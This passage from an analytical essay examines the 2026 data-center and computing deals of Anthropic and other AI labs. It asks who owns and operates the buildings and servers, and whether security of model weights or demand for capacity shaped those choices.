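Four more deals followed in August. One involved Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop sites for Anthropic. The cryptocurrency miner Riot Platforms agreed to lease Anthropic 191 megawatts for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026). The other two deals were with GPU clouds. Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion on computing at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. About a week later, it signed a $35 billion deal with Lambda for roughly 350 megawatts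 in Texas, according to Insider.gr.

Under the Lambda deal, Anthropic would depend on at least two outside companies for its data center. Hut 8, which cash.ch's *Anthropic schliesst anscheinend milliardenschweren Deal mit Nvidia-Partner* describes as a data-center operator, is developing the site. Lambda would rent the building and supply the machines. Tom's Hardware reports that either side could cancel $34.9 billion of the agreement if Lambda didn't secure the lease in time, so Lambda may not have had the building when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Anthropic committed to the deal before the landlord was certain, whereas a lab choosing for security would first want to know who controlled the building.

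The table shows who does what, as far as the public reports go.

| Deal | Building belongs to | Building run by | Servers run by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Fluidstack, November 2025 | Developers, at the sites with known leases | Unclear | Probably Fluidstack |
| SpaceX, from May 2026 | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX |
| Theseus, August 2026 | Macquarie funds and GIC | Theseus | Not stated |
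| Riot Platforms, August 2026 | Riot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nscale, August 2026 | Nscale, or a landlord | Probably Nscale | Nscale |
| Lambda, August 2026 | Hut 8, or its backers | Probably Hut 8 | Lambda |

Anthropic also wanted room to add copies at the same hosts. The Korea Times reported in October that the second Monarch building under discussion would supply 460 megawatts, and that Anthropic had a right of first refusal on a third.

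The money gives a rough idea of how much of this capacity other companies will run. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the prospectus to between $782 billion and $807 billion. They fall into three groups:

| Kind of deal | Partners | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing from a company that normally runs the servers | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | About $476 billion | About 60% |
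| Equipment that Anthropic leases or buys | Broadcom, AMD | About $181 billion | About 23% |
| Future TPU capacity on terms not fully reported | Google and others | $125–150 billion | 16–19% |

Some of these amounts are minimums and others are maximums, so the shares are approximate. They also measure spending, and Anthropic could keep its most valuable weights on a small part of the equipment it controls. Still, at least three-fifths of the money goes to companies whose own staff would ordinarily administer the machines.

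### Who operates what at Theseus

The reports on Anthropic's own data centers seem inconsistent. In June, the company was going to lease and manage them. In August, *Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management, and GIC Announce Strategic Partnership* stated that Theseus would "develop, operate and lease" sites to Anthropic. If Theseus operates the sites, it isn't clear what would be left for Anthropic to manage.

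Funds run by the Australian asset manager Macquarie will own Theseus together with GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Dina wrote that Anthropic won't own, build or fund the sites and will just pay rent. That goes slightly further than the press release, in which the owners promise only "the majority of the equity" for each project. The partners haven't said who will supply the rest.

"Operate" most likely refers to the building, as it often does in this industry. Macquarie's experience is in developing, financing and operating infrastructure, so its company could plausibly supply the guards, power and cooling. The announcement doesn't mention servers. Anthropic has a lot of equipment that needs a building. It has agreed to lease about $161 billion of TPU capacity from Broadcom, and it obtained a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic,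 GIC and Macquarie form venture to build AI data centres* (2026). The Financial Times report on Anthropic Direct also supports this reading, because it described chips that Anthropic controls in buildings that partners manage.

On this reading both reports are right, because Anthropic would manage the machines inside a building that Theseus operates. But the preliminary agreements in June may have been for different sites, which Anthropic would run completely, or Anthropic may have planned in June to run everything and changed its mind by August. The partners promise "permanent operational roles" at the sites without naming the employer, so job advertisements may eventually show who hires the guards and who hires the server technicians.

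If Anthropic does administer the servers, the Theseus arrangement removes the cloud company's administrators and their BMC logins from the trusted computing base. Theseus's guards and cooling engineers would still be near the racks. This arrangement would score five in the worked count, the same as a lab-run lease, because the landlord was already on the list. But the landlord would have many more people on site every day.

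The partners' announcement also calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which could raise the count to six, because in commercial property the term usually means the most important of several tenants. Dina describes the sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone, and the press release also calls them dedicated and purpose-built, so probably nobody else will move in. Anthropic would want the lease to guarantee this, because a landlord with an empty hall has a strong incentive to rent it out.

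The stated purpose of Theseus is again capacity. Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC say that demand for Claude is growing and that meeting it "requires significant new compute". They don't mention protecting weights. The main advantage for Anthropic may be financial, since it pays rent instead of raising the capital for each campus.

### What the labs promise to protect

A lab's published safety framework shows which thieves it has promised to stop, and therefore how much protection it needs from a building. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such frameworks, which describe information security measures for models that could cause severe harm. The three labs' promises differ a good deal.

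| Lab | Promise | Attackers or insiders it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (August 2025) | Stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state from stealing critical model information | State attackers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Put security controls in place for models with High or Critical capabilities | No comparable list |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Be highly protected against most attackers, including company spies and ordinary employees | Insiders with lasting or requested access to systems that process weights; most targeted state attacks |

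OpenAI mainly lists kinds of controls, such as access management and supply-chain security, so it is hard to tell whether it counts an Oracle technician as an insider, a supplier or an attacker.

The security measures in Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a requirement for two people to authorise sensitive actions, and controls on the software that employees can install. On rented machines, the limit on outgoing data is only as reliable as the person who controls the network, because an operator's administrator might be able to copy data from a place where the limit doesn't apply.

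Anthropic's policy also required it to document how a model would meet the security standard in a partner's environment, so it covered the hosts' sites. The argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* was about the hosts' staff.

Under that policy, Anthropic could have weakened its own security promise by running its own servers. Suppose a cloud company's administrator wants to steal the weights for his employer. On Karnofsky's narrow reading of "insider", he belongs to a corporate espionage team, and Anthropic had promised to stop him. If Anthropic takes over the site and hires him to do the same job, he can reach the same machines, but he now has authorised access and counts as a sophisticated insider, whom the promise leaves out. A lab that takes over a facility therefore needs to check whether the change has weakened its written promise.

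None of the three promises requires the lab to own or run a building. xAI has the most control over its buildings but made the least demanding explicit promise about attackers. Anthropic made a more demanding one while renting nearly everything. If security commitments had driven the building choices, we would expect labs with more demanding promises to generally have more control over their buildings.

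### Where capacity explains more

The number of hosts each lab uses is the clearest test of whether security drove these choices, because a lab that put security first would have tried to reduce it. At the start of 2024 OpenAI used one cloud company, and by October 2026 it had announced arrangements with at least five. Anthropic went from two large suppliers to at least six server suppliers. Even xAI, which had its own buildings, had placed Grok with two outside clouds.

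Some hosts were also strange choices for a lab worried mainly about theft. SpaceX develops Grok, and Amazon and Google both compete with Anthropic and invest in it. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic presents those clouds in its prospectus as a way to reach customers, and concedes that depending on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest". Anthropic puts copies of Claude there for the sales, but that doesn't explain why it rents from SpaceX. The obvious reason is a shortage of computing.

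The contracts may contain strict security terms. Anthropic may have its own cameras in SpaceX's halls, or encrypt everything it runs there, and it would have good reason not to advertise this. A lack of security language in a press release is therefore only weak evidence. The choice of host is better evidence, because no contract can remove SpaceX's physical control of its building.

### The restricted clusters

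The best evidence of a security-led decision came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay on slowing AI development. Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

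Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments. This is close to what a security-led lab would do. The clusters also resemble the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves, although Anthropic may use quite different controls.

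The press reports don't make clear whether these clusters are in a building that Anthropic runs. They could be in a locked-down section of Amazon's Indiana campus, or in a hall of leased TPUs in somebody else's data center. The location matters a great deal for the trusted computing base. If the clusters are on Amazon's campus, Anthropic would still depend on Amazon to keep its most valuable models confidential, however few Anthropic employees could log in.

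The delay put Anthropic at a real disadvantage. If a lab's computing grows fourfold a year, the earlier formula gives growth by a factor of about 1.17 in six weeks. Mathur notes that only a few months often separate the leading American labs. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that Anthropic might wait longer if its progress by January wasn't good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

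Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was sceptical of the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when training began. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and said the reason was to protect the weights. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably genuine.

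Most of the other work Amodei described has little to do with who owns the building. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. But flaws in a lab's internal systems can persist whichever data center it uses, so they belong in *s*, the part of the risk that moving doesn't change. Replacing outside software removes suppliers from the trusted computing base but may add new mistakes.

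Anthropic was adding people to the trusted computing base at the same time. According to Johnson, it had given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If that access includes the weights, Anthropic now depends on each of those organisations to keep them confidential. The risk may well be worth taking, because the evaluators can check claims that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

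Anthropic seems to have chosen its buildings for capacity and, more recently, to have chosen which models to put in a few of them for security. That order is reasonable for a company short of computing capacity, and it doesn't require owning a data center. OpenAI's offline systems suggest a similar split, though less is public about which models they protect. The available evidence suggests that xAI has prioritized speed and, since 2026, income from tenants.

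Anthropic will soon have a chance to show whether it wants fewer hosts. It can't easily leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft, because those contracts run into the 2030s. But the initial periods of its SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware. Staying wouldn't show that Anthropic is careless, because it may run only its less sensitive models there. If it leaves while its customers still want more computing than it has, the decision would be hard to explain by capacity alone.
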